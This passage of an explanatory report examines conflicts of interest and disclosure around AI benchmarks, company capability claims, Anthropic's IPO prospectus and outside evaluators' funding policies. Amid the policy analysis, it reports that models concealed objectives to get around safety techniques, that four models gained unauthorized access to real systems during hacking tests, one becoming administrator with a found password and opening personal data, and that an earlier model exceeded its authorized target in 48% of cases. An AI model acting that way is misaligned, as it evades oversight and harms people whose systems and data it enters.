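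The social media figures may not apply to AI. Social media researchers often depend on platforms for data, which gives them a particular reason to work with companies. Researchers who study AI models may depend on developers for computing power, early access and future jobs, so undisclosed ties are probably not rare among them, but any estimate of how common they are would be a guess.

### The philosophers' letter

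In July 2026 Callender and Cailin O'Connor, who also worked on the social media audit, published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose ties to industry. About 170 people had signed it by the time the two explained their reasons on a philosophy blog. They point out that technology companies now pay for research on AI ethics through labs, centers, fellowships and consulting, while philosophy has almost no norms on disclosure. In UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), O'Connor says that links between philosophy and industry have grown considerably in the past five years. Callender and O'Connor also note in the letter, which Leiter Reports (2026) quotes, that philosophers' writing about AI now reaches audiences well outside the universities.

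Funding can influence which questions a philosopher raises, how much space she gives to awkward objections, and how strong a conclusion she draws. It can also skew a whole field if the people whom companies fund publish more than their opponents. Funding can have these effects even though readers can judge a philosopher's whole argument on the page, while they can't see how a scientist handled her data. Victor Kumar, a philosopher enthusiastic about AI, makes this point in Open Questions' *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, although he is mostly critical of the letter.

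O'Connor and Callender call this the "tobacco strategy," after the industry that developed it. Even if every study is accurate, a soda company can draw attention away from sugar by funding research on exercise, and a social media company can draw attention away from its platform by funding research on how users spread misinformation.

Kumar accepts that journals should require disclosure, but he mainly objects that the letter focuses on the wrong bias. He argues that most philosophical writing on AI is critical of it, and that philosophers have professional reasons to keep criticizing it, since journals and grant committees reward people who find ethical problems. Academics also have personal reasons to dislike a technology that writes their students' essays and might lower their status. He adds that the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding and prioritizes social justice,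 influences research more than Google does. Because so much of the pressure favors criticism, he thinks a few enthusiasts with industry money make the field slightly more balanced.

Callender replied that a minority can do great damage. Public and charitable money paid for most of the research linking tobacco to cancer, and a handful of scientists still spread doubt about climate change, because companies used their work in testimony and in the media. Kumar answered that he worried more about professional and social incentives, which he thinks distort philosophy more.

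Both could be right, and neither has measured the size of the effects. Kumar's argument also supports broader disclosure. He acknowledges that under the letter's proposal, authors would declare all external funding, which would include grants from Mellon.

Intellectual commitments are harder to deal with. *Science* asks about them, but Lin worries about where this would end, citing voting records as an example. A practical reason to concentrate on money is that a consulting fee may not appear anywhere unless the recipient discloses it, whereas people with strong views about AI have usually expressed them in public, where a reader can find them in a few minutes.

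Lin, another philosopher, said that he couldn't possibly work out who had sponsored all of his conference trips over the past 20 years. A 36-month limit like NeurIPS's would make this much easier, though Lin considers any requirement to report all travel excessive. Callender replied that drug companies once paid for doctors to visit the Bahamas and Paris, and that if AI ethics conferences were all lavish, held in Hawaii and closed to anyone who had advocated regulation, people would start to wonder.

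Daniel Greco, who disclosed that he does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but asked whether bans would come next. Kumar has the same fear. He notes that if signatories really believed AI companies resemble tobacco companies, they would want more than a line in the endnotes. Callender said he and O'Connor were asking only for transparency, although he thinks cutting ties is right in special cases such as tobacco.

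Kumar says in his essay that he has taken no money from the AI industry, and at the end he discloses a grant on AI and politics that came partly from the John Templeton Foundation. This disclosure is useful to readers because he argues that they overlook funders outside industry.

### FrontierMath

Contracts can also stop authors from disclosing an interest. The best-known example in AI is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organization, built with money from OpenAI. Epoch AI gave a full account of the arrangement only after people complained. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms.

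The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns them, and it received the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch later held back. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written agreement to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

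The agreement also barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission but had not received it when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing its o3 model in December, with a FrontierMath score among the headline results. Epoch then updated its paper and announced the partnership, but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions. It disclosed this in January 2025, after contributors and outside researchers raised concerns.

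For several weeks, readers of the FrontierMath paper could not have known that a leading AI company had paid for the benchmark. They could not have known who had the answers until about a month after the funding became public.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems also didn't know about the sponsor. Epoch says its contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and admits that its communication "should have been more systematic and transparent." Had they known, some contributors might have refused to help a particular company or asked for more money. They were in a worse position than readers because they could not take their work back once they found out.

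OpenAI could have gained an unfair advantage by training o3 on the answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said at the time that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that it trained on them. But a company can also benefit from a test without training on it. Its engineers can try several versions of a model on the real questions and keep the best, much as Meta could on Chatbot Arena, and they can learn which kinds of mathematics need more work. OpenAI's competitors couldn't do either, because they didn't have the problems.

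Epoch's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems. OpenAI owns these too and receives the questions but not the solutions. A model that had memorized answers should do noticeably worse on the holdout set than on the other 250 problems.

This check would catch blatant cheating but not a small advantage. If a model can truly solve 25% of problems like these, luck alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the two sets, because the holdout set has only 50 problems. A five-point gain from seeing the answers would probably go unnoticed. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the holdout problems, but that would require deliberate deception and carry the risk that one of them might talk.

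The most informative check was Epoch's own later test. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o3 solved about 25% of the problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%.

The gap has several innocent explanations. OpenAI had let the model use much more computing power in December, the version it released was different, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, for a less generous setup, that was close to Epoch's, but people remembered the higher one. The episode shows why it mattered that Epoch had kept the right to publish its own results, though it doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems.

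Epoch has promised that in future it will tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and will publish sponsorship and data access agreements without waiting to be asked. It didn't promise to stop accepting money from developers, and it announced in the same statement that OpenAI had commissioned even harder problems. It argues that good benchmarks are expensive and that industry sponsors make them more influential.

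A stricter conference rule might have helped, but only indirectly. If Epoch had submitted the paper to NeurIPS, it would have had to name OpenAI in the final version or withdraw. Knowing this in advance, Epoch could have refused a contract that gave OpenAI control over the disclosure. Because arXiv's format rules don't cover funding, Epoch could post the paper there without facing that choice.

### Who owns the leaderboards?

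FrontierMath's ownership became a scandal because nobody had disclosed it. The owners of several influential leaderboards also have ties to the companies they rank, but those ties are public.

On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its founders turned it into a company, LMArena, in 2025. That May the company raised $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and other developers on the leaderboard. Later that year LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so some of the companies it ranks can also be its customers.

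Scale AI sells training data to AI developers. It also tests their models, including Meta's, and publishes the results on leaderboards. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely cited index of models' abilities, sells subscriptions and custom tests to businesses. Its early backers include Nat Friedman, who paid for the FrontierMath pilot and took a job at Meta in 2025.

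None of this shows that anyone has changed a ranking to please an owner or customer. Obvious favoritism would also be risky, since a leaderboard is worth little if people don't trust it. But leaderboard operators make many decisions that outsiders rarely notice and that could favor one company over another, such as which version of a model to test, how much computing power to allow and how to combine scores from different tests.

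*The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues that revealed Meta's 27 private variants, is the most prominent criticism of Chatbot Arena, but several of its authors had a stake in the rankings. They were from Cohere, an AI developer whose models competed on the leaderboard. Others came from universities, including Princeton and Stanford. The paper also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the arena's comparison data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together accounted for about 30%. Developers can use this data to tune their models to voters' tastes. LMArena disputed some of the paper's calculations and said that it offered private testing to all developers.

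Cohere's interest is a reason to check the paper's interpretation carefully, especially its claim that the system was unfair to smaller developers. It matters much less for the number of variants Meta tested, which is on record. Cohere's stake may even have been useful, because a company that suspects it is losing unfairly has the motive and the money to investigate.

Readers could also see that stake, since Cohere's name was on the title page and most people who follow AI know that it sells models. "Scale AI" on the title page of a benchmark paper is less informative, because it doesn't show that Meta bought almost half of the company.

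## What do AI companies disclose when they announce capabilities?

Readers know without a disclosure statement that OpenAI gains when people admire its models. They can't tell whether a company ran tests it didn't report, chose a favorable setup for the ones it did, or gave something to the partners who praise the model. They also can't tell how much stock the staff who speak for the company own, which could be worth a few thousand dollars or several billion.

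### Two launches

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reported near-perfect scores on several benchmarks, including 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a closed press briefing that day by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

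Anthropic announced its new models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing before release, wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and helped the company's engineers with "otherwise-infeasible software migrations."

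Outsiders can check some of these claims much more easily than others. A proof-checking program can test the Fermat proof, and physicists can read the black hole solutions. But only Anthropic's engineers, who have a stake in the answer, know whether the migrations were infeasible without the model.

Readers also need to know how many open problems the model attempted to interpret the black hole result. If it solved two out of four, it has remarkable ability in physics. Two out of 400 would be a 0.5% success rate, which would still be impressive but would mean something quite different to a laboratory deciding whether to buy the model.

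OpenAI's post has a similar gap. The company built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards," while Astra did so in 0%. How reassuring the 0% is depends on the number of cases. Zero failures in 100 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%. The comparison would also be unfair if Astra had safeguards switched on, and OpenAI's wording leaves that unclear.

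Setups can matter even more than sample sizes, as o3's two very different FrontierMath scores showed.

### Partners who praise the model

Launch posts often quote business partners. OpenAI's quotes the makers of Devin, a coding agent, who report that Astra achieves "state-of-the-art performance on our internal testing benchmark." Nobody else can run that benchmark, because it is internal. Devin's makers must have had the model before the public did, since they had results on launch day. Early access is a benefit under the FTC's endorsement guides, although most readers would probably expect a launch partner to have it. They would be less likely to expect a discount or a marketing deal.

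Some partners have far more at stake. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon has invested in Anthropic, sells it chips and cloud computing, and offers Claude to its own business customers. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, but it doesn't publish the percentage it owns. If an Amazon executive tells customers that Claude is the best model for their work, she is recommending a product her company resells, made by a company that is both an Amazon customer and one of Amazon's largest investments.

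### System cards

System cards contain much more about testing than launch posts do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers resistance to misuse, errors, deception and how easily the model's reasoning can be monitored. It includes results from two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The outside alignment tests fill about two pages and the institute's work on monitoring fills about one, compared with 27 pages for OpenAI's own monitoring tests.

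OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) usefully separates the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether a model had reached a risk threshold from "additional informational assessments." Without that separation, a company could decide which tests counted after seeing the results. The card also has a change log, so readers can check whether OpenAI revised it after the launch.

System cards are no longer entirely voluntary. A California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. In it, developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law doesn't require a company to report what it paid those evaluators or which of the card's authors own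 shares.

A medical journal's disclosure form covers a named author, but most launch posts appear under the company's name, so readers usually have no individual to look up.

The best wider comparison is the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, but some of the fall may not reflect greater secrecy because the researchers had changed both the indicators and the list of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. Across the index, companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after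 release.

The index measures openness about models, so a company could score 100 without disclosing what its chief scientist owns. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose more.

### What changes when a company sells shares

Anthropic made its offering documents public on October 26, 2026. It set the price at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, for about $93.5 billion. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but Nolan reported nine days later that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

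The main document in an offering is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances, risks and owners. The company files it with the SEC as part of a registration statement. The SEC reviews the filing but doesn't vouch for it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus."

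Investors can enforce accuracy by suing under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers of newly registered shares seek damages if the registration statement contained an important false claim or left out a fact it needed to include. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. A buyer who paid $83 a share and sold at $60 before suing could recover up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that the company proves had other causes.

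| Where a company makes a claim | What investors generally have to prove | Does the law specially protect forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement for a first sale of shares | The claim was misleading in an important way | No |
| A listed company's reports and earnings calls | The same, and that the company knew or was reckless | Yes, with adequate warnings |
| A private company's blog or pitch to investors | The same, and that the company knew or was reckless | No |

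A 1995 law, which Congress passed to discourage weak lawsuits, shields a listed company from private suits over a forecast if the company gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The law doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering, although courts may still excuse a prediction that came with specific warnings. An Anthropic executive who predicts what Claude will do in 2028 is better protected on an earnings call now than she would have been in the prospectus. A speaker's interests can already influence forecasts more than other claims, and this law reduces the legal risk of getting them wrong.

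### Silence around the offering

A company preparing to sell shares must not try to build public interest in them before it files a registration statement, and afterward it has to make most written offers through the prospectus. In June, Anthropic published a notice that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The notice was a few sentences long, cited the SEC rule that allowed it, and included no price, number of shares or reason to buy them.

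But Anthropic published its claims about black holes and Fermat's Last Theorem two weeks after the prospectus became public. An SEC rule lets companies keep releasing ordinary factual information to customers during an offering, though it doesn't cover forecasts by a company that isn't yet listed. A product launch can plausibly qualify. Investors can also read a launch post, so the restrictions depend partly on whom the company says it is addressing.

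Interviews can fall under the restrictions on what a company says publicly around a stock offering. Google's founders gave one to *Playboy* before the company's 2004 offering, and the magazine published it while the restrictions applied. Google then added the whole interview to its prospectus, which made it subject to the same liability as the financial statements.

The banks selling the shares are also barred by FINRA from publishing research on the company for at least ten days after a first offering. Smaller "emerging growth" companies are exempt, but Anthropic is too large to qualify. Banks customarily wait 25 days, which in this case would end in mid-December. The rule stops banks from promoting shares they have just sold, but it also keeps some of the analysts who know the company best from publishing. In the meantime, investors have to rely on the prospectus, independent analysts,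 and bloggers.

Anthropic barred the bankers on its offering from OpenAI work for six months, according to a Reuters report described by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO*. This cooling-off period presumably exists to protect Anthropic's secrets more than the public.

### What Anthropic told investors

The section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also contains several capability claims, most of them in the form of warnings:

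- Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research.
- They have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."
- Four of them gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information.
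- Their capabilities may advance faster than Anthropic can develop and test safety measures.

Nolan (2026) quotes the first two in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and Mills reports the others. Mills also reports that the company said it found no evidence of the four models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Mills calls the filing "unusually candid." Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads AI companies' documents closely, thinks it is not candid enough. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business trouble, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also reads the core business plan as "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

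That is a striking thing to tell investors. It is also a forecast that supports a high share price.

The warnings are weaker evidence than they look, because a company that lists a risk in its prospectus is harder to sue when the risk comes true, which gives its lawyers a reason to list everything. A statement against the speaker's interest normally deserves extra weight, but this legal protection means that even a warning like "our product might end civilization" partly serves the company. Anthropic had less choice about disclosing the hacking incidents, since a federal appeals court held in 2023, in a case against Facebook, that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if the harm has already happened. The incidents are the most informative part of the list because they are particular events that investors could later prove or disprove, while a general warning about humanity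 commits the company to very little.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus is also for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it has little on risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, the listed risks include politicians or regulators punishing Anthropic for its views on AI safety, views that somebody worried about AI might regard as a benefit.

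### What the insiders own

Outsiders could only guess at the holdings of Anthropic's founders until the company filed its prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the prospectus figures in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Each of the seven co-founders had between 232 million and 244 million shares, counting some options and promised stock. At the offering price, Dario Amodei's 240.6 million shares were worth about $20 billion, ignoring the cost of exercising his options. A 1% change in the share price would change their value by about $200 million.

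The filing lists all seven co-founders as selling stockholders, but they could have sold only a small part of their stakes. They held about 1.69 billion shares, and existing owners sold 23.6 million in total, so the co-founders kept more than 98% even if nobody else sold any. They have promised to give away most of their wealth, which weakens the purely personal motive, but they still want the shares to be worth a lot.

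The table of owners includes people who make many of Anthropic's public claims, such as Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute. It leaves out Benjamin Mann, who has been there since the beginning but isn't formally a co-founder, and nearly all of the more than 5,000 other employees. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo expected many of them to become millionaires when trading began. Anthropic's directors and senior executives will now have to report most trades in its shares within two business days. Researchers outside that group don't have to report their trades to the public, even if they sell $3 million of stock the week before posting that progress has stalled.

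The prospectus also describes an attempt to remove a conflict of interest rather than disclose it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees Anthropic intends to be "financially disinterested," elects a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the people with the most money at stake would have final authority.

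### Who else has filed

ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft in June 2026. Anthropic reached the market first. When Brockman welcomed the press to the AGI era in September, OpenAI was planning to sell shares and making about the largest capability claim possible. Because its draft was confidential, the public had no prospectus to compare with that claim.

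SpaceX, which owns xAI, was also moving toward a listing in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for years and publish their executives' holdings. But AI is only part of what they sell, so a problem with one model may be too small to matter to their shareholders. A similar problem at Anthropic could affect almost the whole business.

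### Punishing false claims

American authorities have punished several companies, most of them small, for "AI washing," which means exaggerating or inventing a product's use of AI.

Delphia, an investment adviser, told clients that it fed their spending and social media data into an AI system that helped pick investments. It had collected some data but had not used it that way. The firm admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims. In 2024 it paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

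Presto Automation, then listed on Nasdaq, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that workers abroad had intervened in the vast majority of orders. The settlement in January 2025 included no fine, partly because Presto was in poor financial condition.

The third case is a criminal one against Albert Saniger, who raised more than $40 million for Nate, a shopping app that he said could complete purchases without human help. He claimed automation rates above 90%. Prosecutors charged him with fraud in April 2025, alleging that the true rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. Each of the two charges carries up to 20 years in prison.

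In all three cases, an investigator could compare the claim with a fact that existed at the time, such as how many orders a human had handled. Bias from a conflict of interest is usually harder to find, because an engineer who sincerely overrates her own company's model hasn't invented anything. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company hides important facts about its basis. Courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts, and "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" might well count as one.

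Undisclosed interests are even harder to pursue. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that an omission violates the main rule against securities fraud only if it turns something the speaker did say into a half-truth. An executive who praises a model without mentioning her shares has probably not told a half-truth, since people assume she owns some.

### AI disclosure through securities filings

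Strauss and colleagues, who compared the research topics of companies and universities, have proposed using securities filings to make AI companies disclose more. Tim O'Reilly, one of the group, had made a related argument in 2023, comparing AI with accounting, where companies report in standard formats. He suggested that disclosure start with the measurements developers already use to run their own systems.

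Filings have advantages over system cards. Companies have to produce them on a schedule, not only when they have something to launch. Executives sign them, and investors can sue over them. If every publicly traded developer reported its number of serious incidents each quarter, a reader could notice when one company's number doubled or when the company stopped reporting it.

Private companies don't have to make public filings, so OpenAI could announce AGI without one. A rule written only for listed companies would also give developers another reason to stay private. Congress could extend the rule to large private companies, but it would need a different justification, since securities law exists to protect investors.

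That purpose also limits what listed companies must disclose. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Suppose a model helps somebody carry out a fraud that costs strangers $50 million, and the developer owes them nothing. For a company worth a trillion dollars, the loss equals 0.005% of its value, so its lawyers could reasonably leave the fraud out of its disclosures, even though it would matter to the victims.

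### Employees who post for themselves

Much of what the public hears about unreleased models comes from staff posts on social media. These posts can be more informative than a launch announcement because a communications department hasn't edited them, but they can also be advertising.

Under the FTC's guides, an employee who recommends her employer's product should reveal that she works there. The agency advises that naming the company in a profile isn't enough, because people who see a single post often don't look at the profile. The guides don't call for her to disclose the size of her shareholding. Many employees add that their views are their own, which tells readers that the company didn't approve the post, but not how large a financial stake the author has in the company.

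Executives have less freedom to speak personally. When Elon Musk posted in 2018 that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, the SEC treated the post as a misleading statement to investors, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million.

Companies mostly keep their rules on staff posts internal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rule that requires employees to mention their equity. A company in the middle of an offering has a strong reason to tell all staff not to mention the shares, since the SEC might treat an enthusiastic post as an illegal offer.

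It is hard to stop an AI company's employees from talking about the technology. In September 2026, while the SEC had the company's draft filing, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that a colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The colleague likely owned Anthropic shares. If so, he was probably speaking against his financial interest, which is a reason to think he was sincere but not that his estimate is accurate. Many early employees joined Anthropic because they already feared AI, and for them a high estimate is also a way to stay consistent with that fear.

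## What do outside evaluators disclose?

Outside evaluators are organizations other than the developer that test AI models or review a developer's risk claims. Readers turn to them because they usually don't own shares in the developer, as Anthropic's staff do. But evaluators need money, and only developers can give them access to the models. Several publish policies on how they handle this, and the policies differ on whether evaluators may take a developer's money.

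### The written policies

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, refuses payment from AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models. It calls the amount "significant" but gives no dollar value.

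Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. It turns down any fee that depends on the result, and it accepts no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

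Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI, had done no paid evaluations by November 3, 2026, though its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to charge developers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave it no money, but 6% of its revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations.

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money from others. In each public report, it discloses which arrangement applied.

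The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so taxpayers pay for its tests. It doesn't appear to publish its own conflict-of-interest policy for testers, but the general rules for civil servants apply to them. They must tell their department about any shares or business interests, their own or their close family's, that they could advance through their position. They may also need permission to take an outside job for up to two years after leaving. As with researchers on US Public Health Service grants, these disclosures go to the employer rather than to readers.

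A government can also have its own stake in the companies it tests. In 2025, Britain signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that included exploring the use of their models in public services.

Government evaluators have written more about disclosing their methods than their interests. The UK AI Security Institute describes a paper by its Canadian counterpart that calls for openness about a test's purpose and method. The paper makes exceptions for dangerous details, such as ways around a model's safeguards.

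| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | SecureBio | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | None | Market rate, whatever the result | Allowed; no paid evaluations so far | Costs, on some projects | Public funding |
| Donations | None from frontier company employees | No separate grants from companies it tests | Accepted from developers and their staff | Not covered in its principles | Public funding |
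| Equity | Not covered in its public summary | No investments from companies it tests | The organization holds none in developers | No developer may control its work | Staff declare relevant shares |
| Recusal | Reduces conflicts where possible | Anyone with a financial interest | Anyone who works for the developer or has a significant stake in it | Not covered in its principles | General civil service rules |
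| Free computing | Uses free tokens | Not covered | Allowed, with disclosure | Not covered | No published rule |
| What readers learn | Remaining conflicts, in each assessment | No stated commitment | Share of revenue each year; relevant funding with each result | Funding and other conflicts, in each report | No routine disclosure of testers' interests |

METR names many of its funders, including Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute, but it doesn't say how much each gave. Transluce's policy gives percentages without names, so readers can't tell whether the 32% from Anthropic employees came from one person or forty. A single donor giving that much could do serious damage by withdrawing, while forty employees giving the same total would be much less of a threat.

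Transluce's definitions also affect what these numbers cover. It counts a donor as a developer's employee only if she worked there when she gave, so an engineer who left Anthropic in March and donated in April would fall outside the 32%. But it counts money from a closely affiliated body, such as the OpenAI Foundation, as the developer's, so a company can't make its payments look independent by sending them through its own charity.

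Large commercial firms have also become evaluators. Anthropic uses the consulting company Accenture, which has an obvious conflict of interest because it also earns money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models. In December 2025, Accenture announced a business group devoted to those models and said that about 30,000 of its staff would receive training on Claude. It doesn't appear to have published a policy on conflicts of interest in its evaluation work.

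### AEF-1, clause by clause

The closest thing to a common rule is AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025. The forum is a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. SecureBio also helped write the standard, so some of the organizations that follow the rules drafted them. The standard covers access, control over the analysis, and the handling of sensitive information, and its second part deals with conflicts of interest.

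Under Clause 2.2, the evaluator confirms that the "system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company whose model is being tested. As Bak-Coleman points out, the clause would not stop an evaluator controlled by Anthropic from testing an OpenAI model. SecureBio's own rule is broader and bars any AI developer from controlling its research.

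Clause 2.3 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it, but leaves them considerable freedom over what the policy contains. METR and Transluce have both used AEF-1. METR refuses donations from Anthropic's employees, while Transluce received almost a third of its revenue from them.

Clause 2.4 of AEF-1 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation. The third item covers equity that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it in any evaluation of OpenAI that follows AEF-1.

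Evaluators also have to decide which personal shareholdings count. Transluce's definition of direct equity excludes shares held through a diversified fund. Otherwise, nearly everyone with a pension would have a conflict of interest involving Google. Its recusal rule also covers the interests of a spouse, partner or dependents. AEF-1's checklist has no specific question that would reveal shares owned by a sister.

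In a checklist specific to the evaluation, the evaluator states whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors" (clause 2.4, fifth item).

Suppose that an evaluator tests an Anthropic model with a team of three:

- The first also has a part-time job at Google. The evaluator must answer "yes" to the employment question, because Google is a direct competitor.
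- The second has a husband who owns $20,000 of Anthropic shares. The evaluator should disclose this as a potential conflict, but it doesn't affect the answer about employment.
- The third left Anthropic in the spring, owns no shares and has a job offer from OpenAI. She doesn't affect the answer either, since the question covers only jobs that people hold during the evaluation.

Answering "yes" discloses the tie to readers, but whether the person stays on the team depends on the evaluator's own policy. Transluce's minimum rule would remove the second person if $20,000 counts as significant, a word the policy doesn't define. The rule would not necessarily remove the Google employee, because it applies only to people with ties to the developer being tested.

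The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could still cover the third person's old job and her offer, but only if someone decided they were relevant. Bak-Coleman criticizes the missing look-back period, which is routine at scientific journals.

### New terms in the autumn of 2026

A company can influence an evaluation by paying for it or by having a say over the text. On September 1, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model. In a note on independence above the summary, METR disclosed that it was unpaid, that it wrote the first draft, and that Anthropic could then "review and edit the text." METR approved the final version, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

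Much of the evidence also came from Anthropic. METR relied mainly on the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and background information on earlier models. It had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. A reader who knew only that Anthropic had paid nothing would have overestimated how independent the summary was.

Later that month, the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access inside a company. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outsiders while doubts remained about the science and the evaluators' independence.

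The forum responded on September 18 with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It set out five conditions:

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control. No frontier AI company should own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no reward should depend on what they find.
- Each company should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
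- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. Companies may redact material only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the board.
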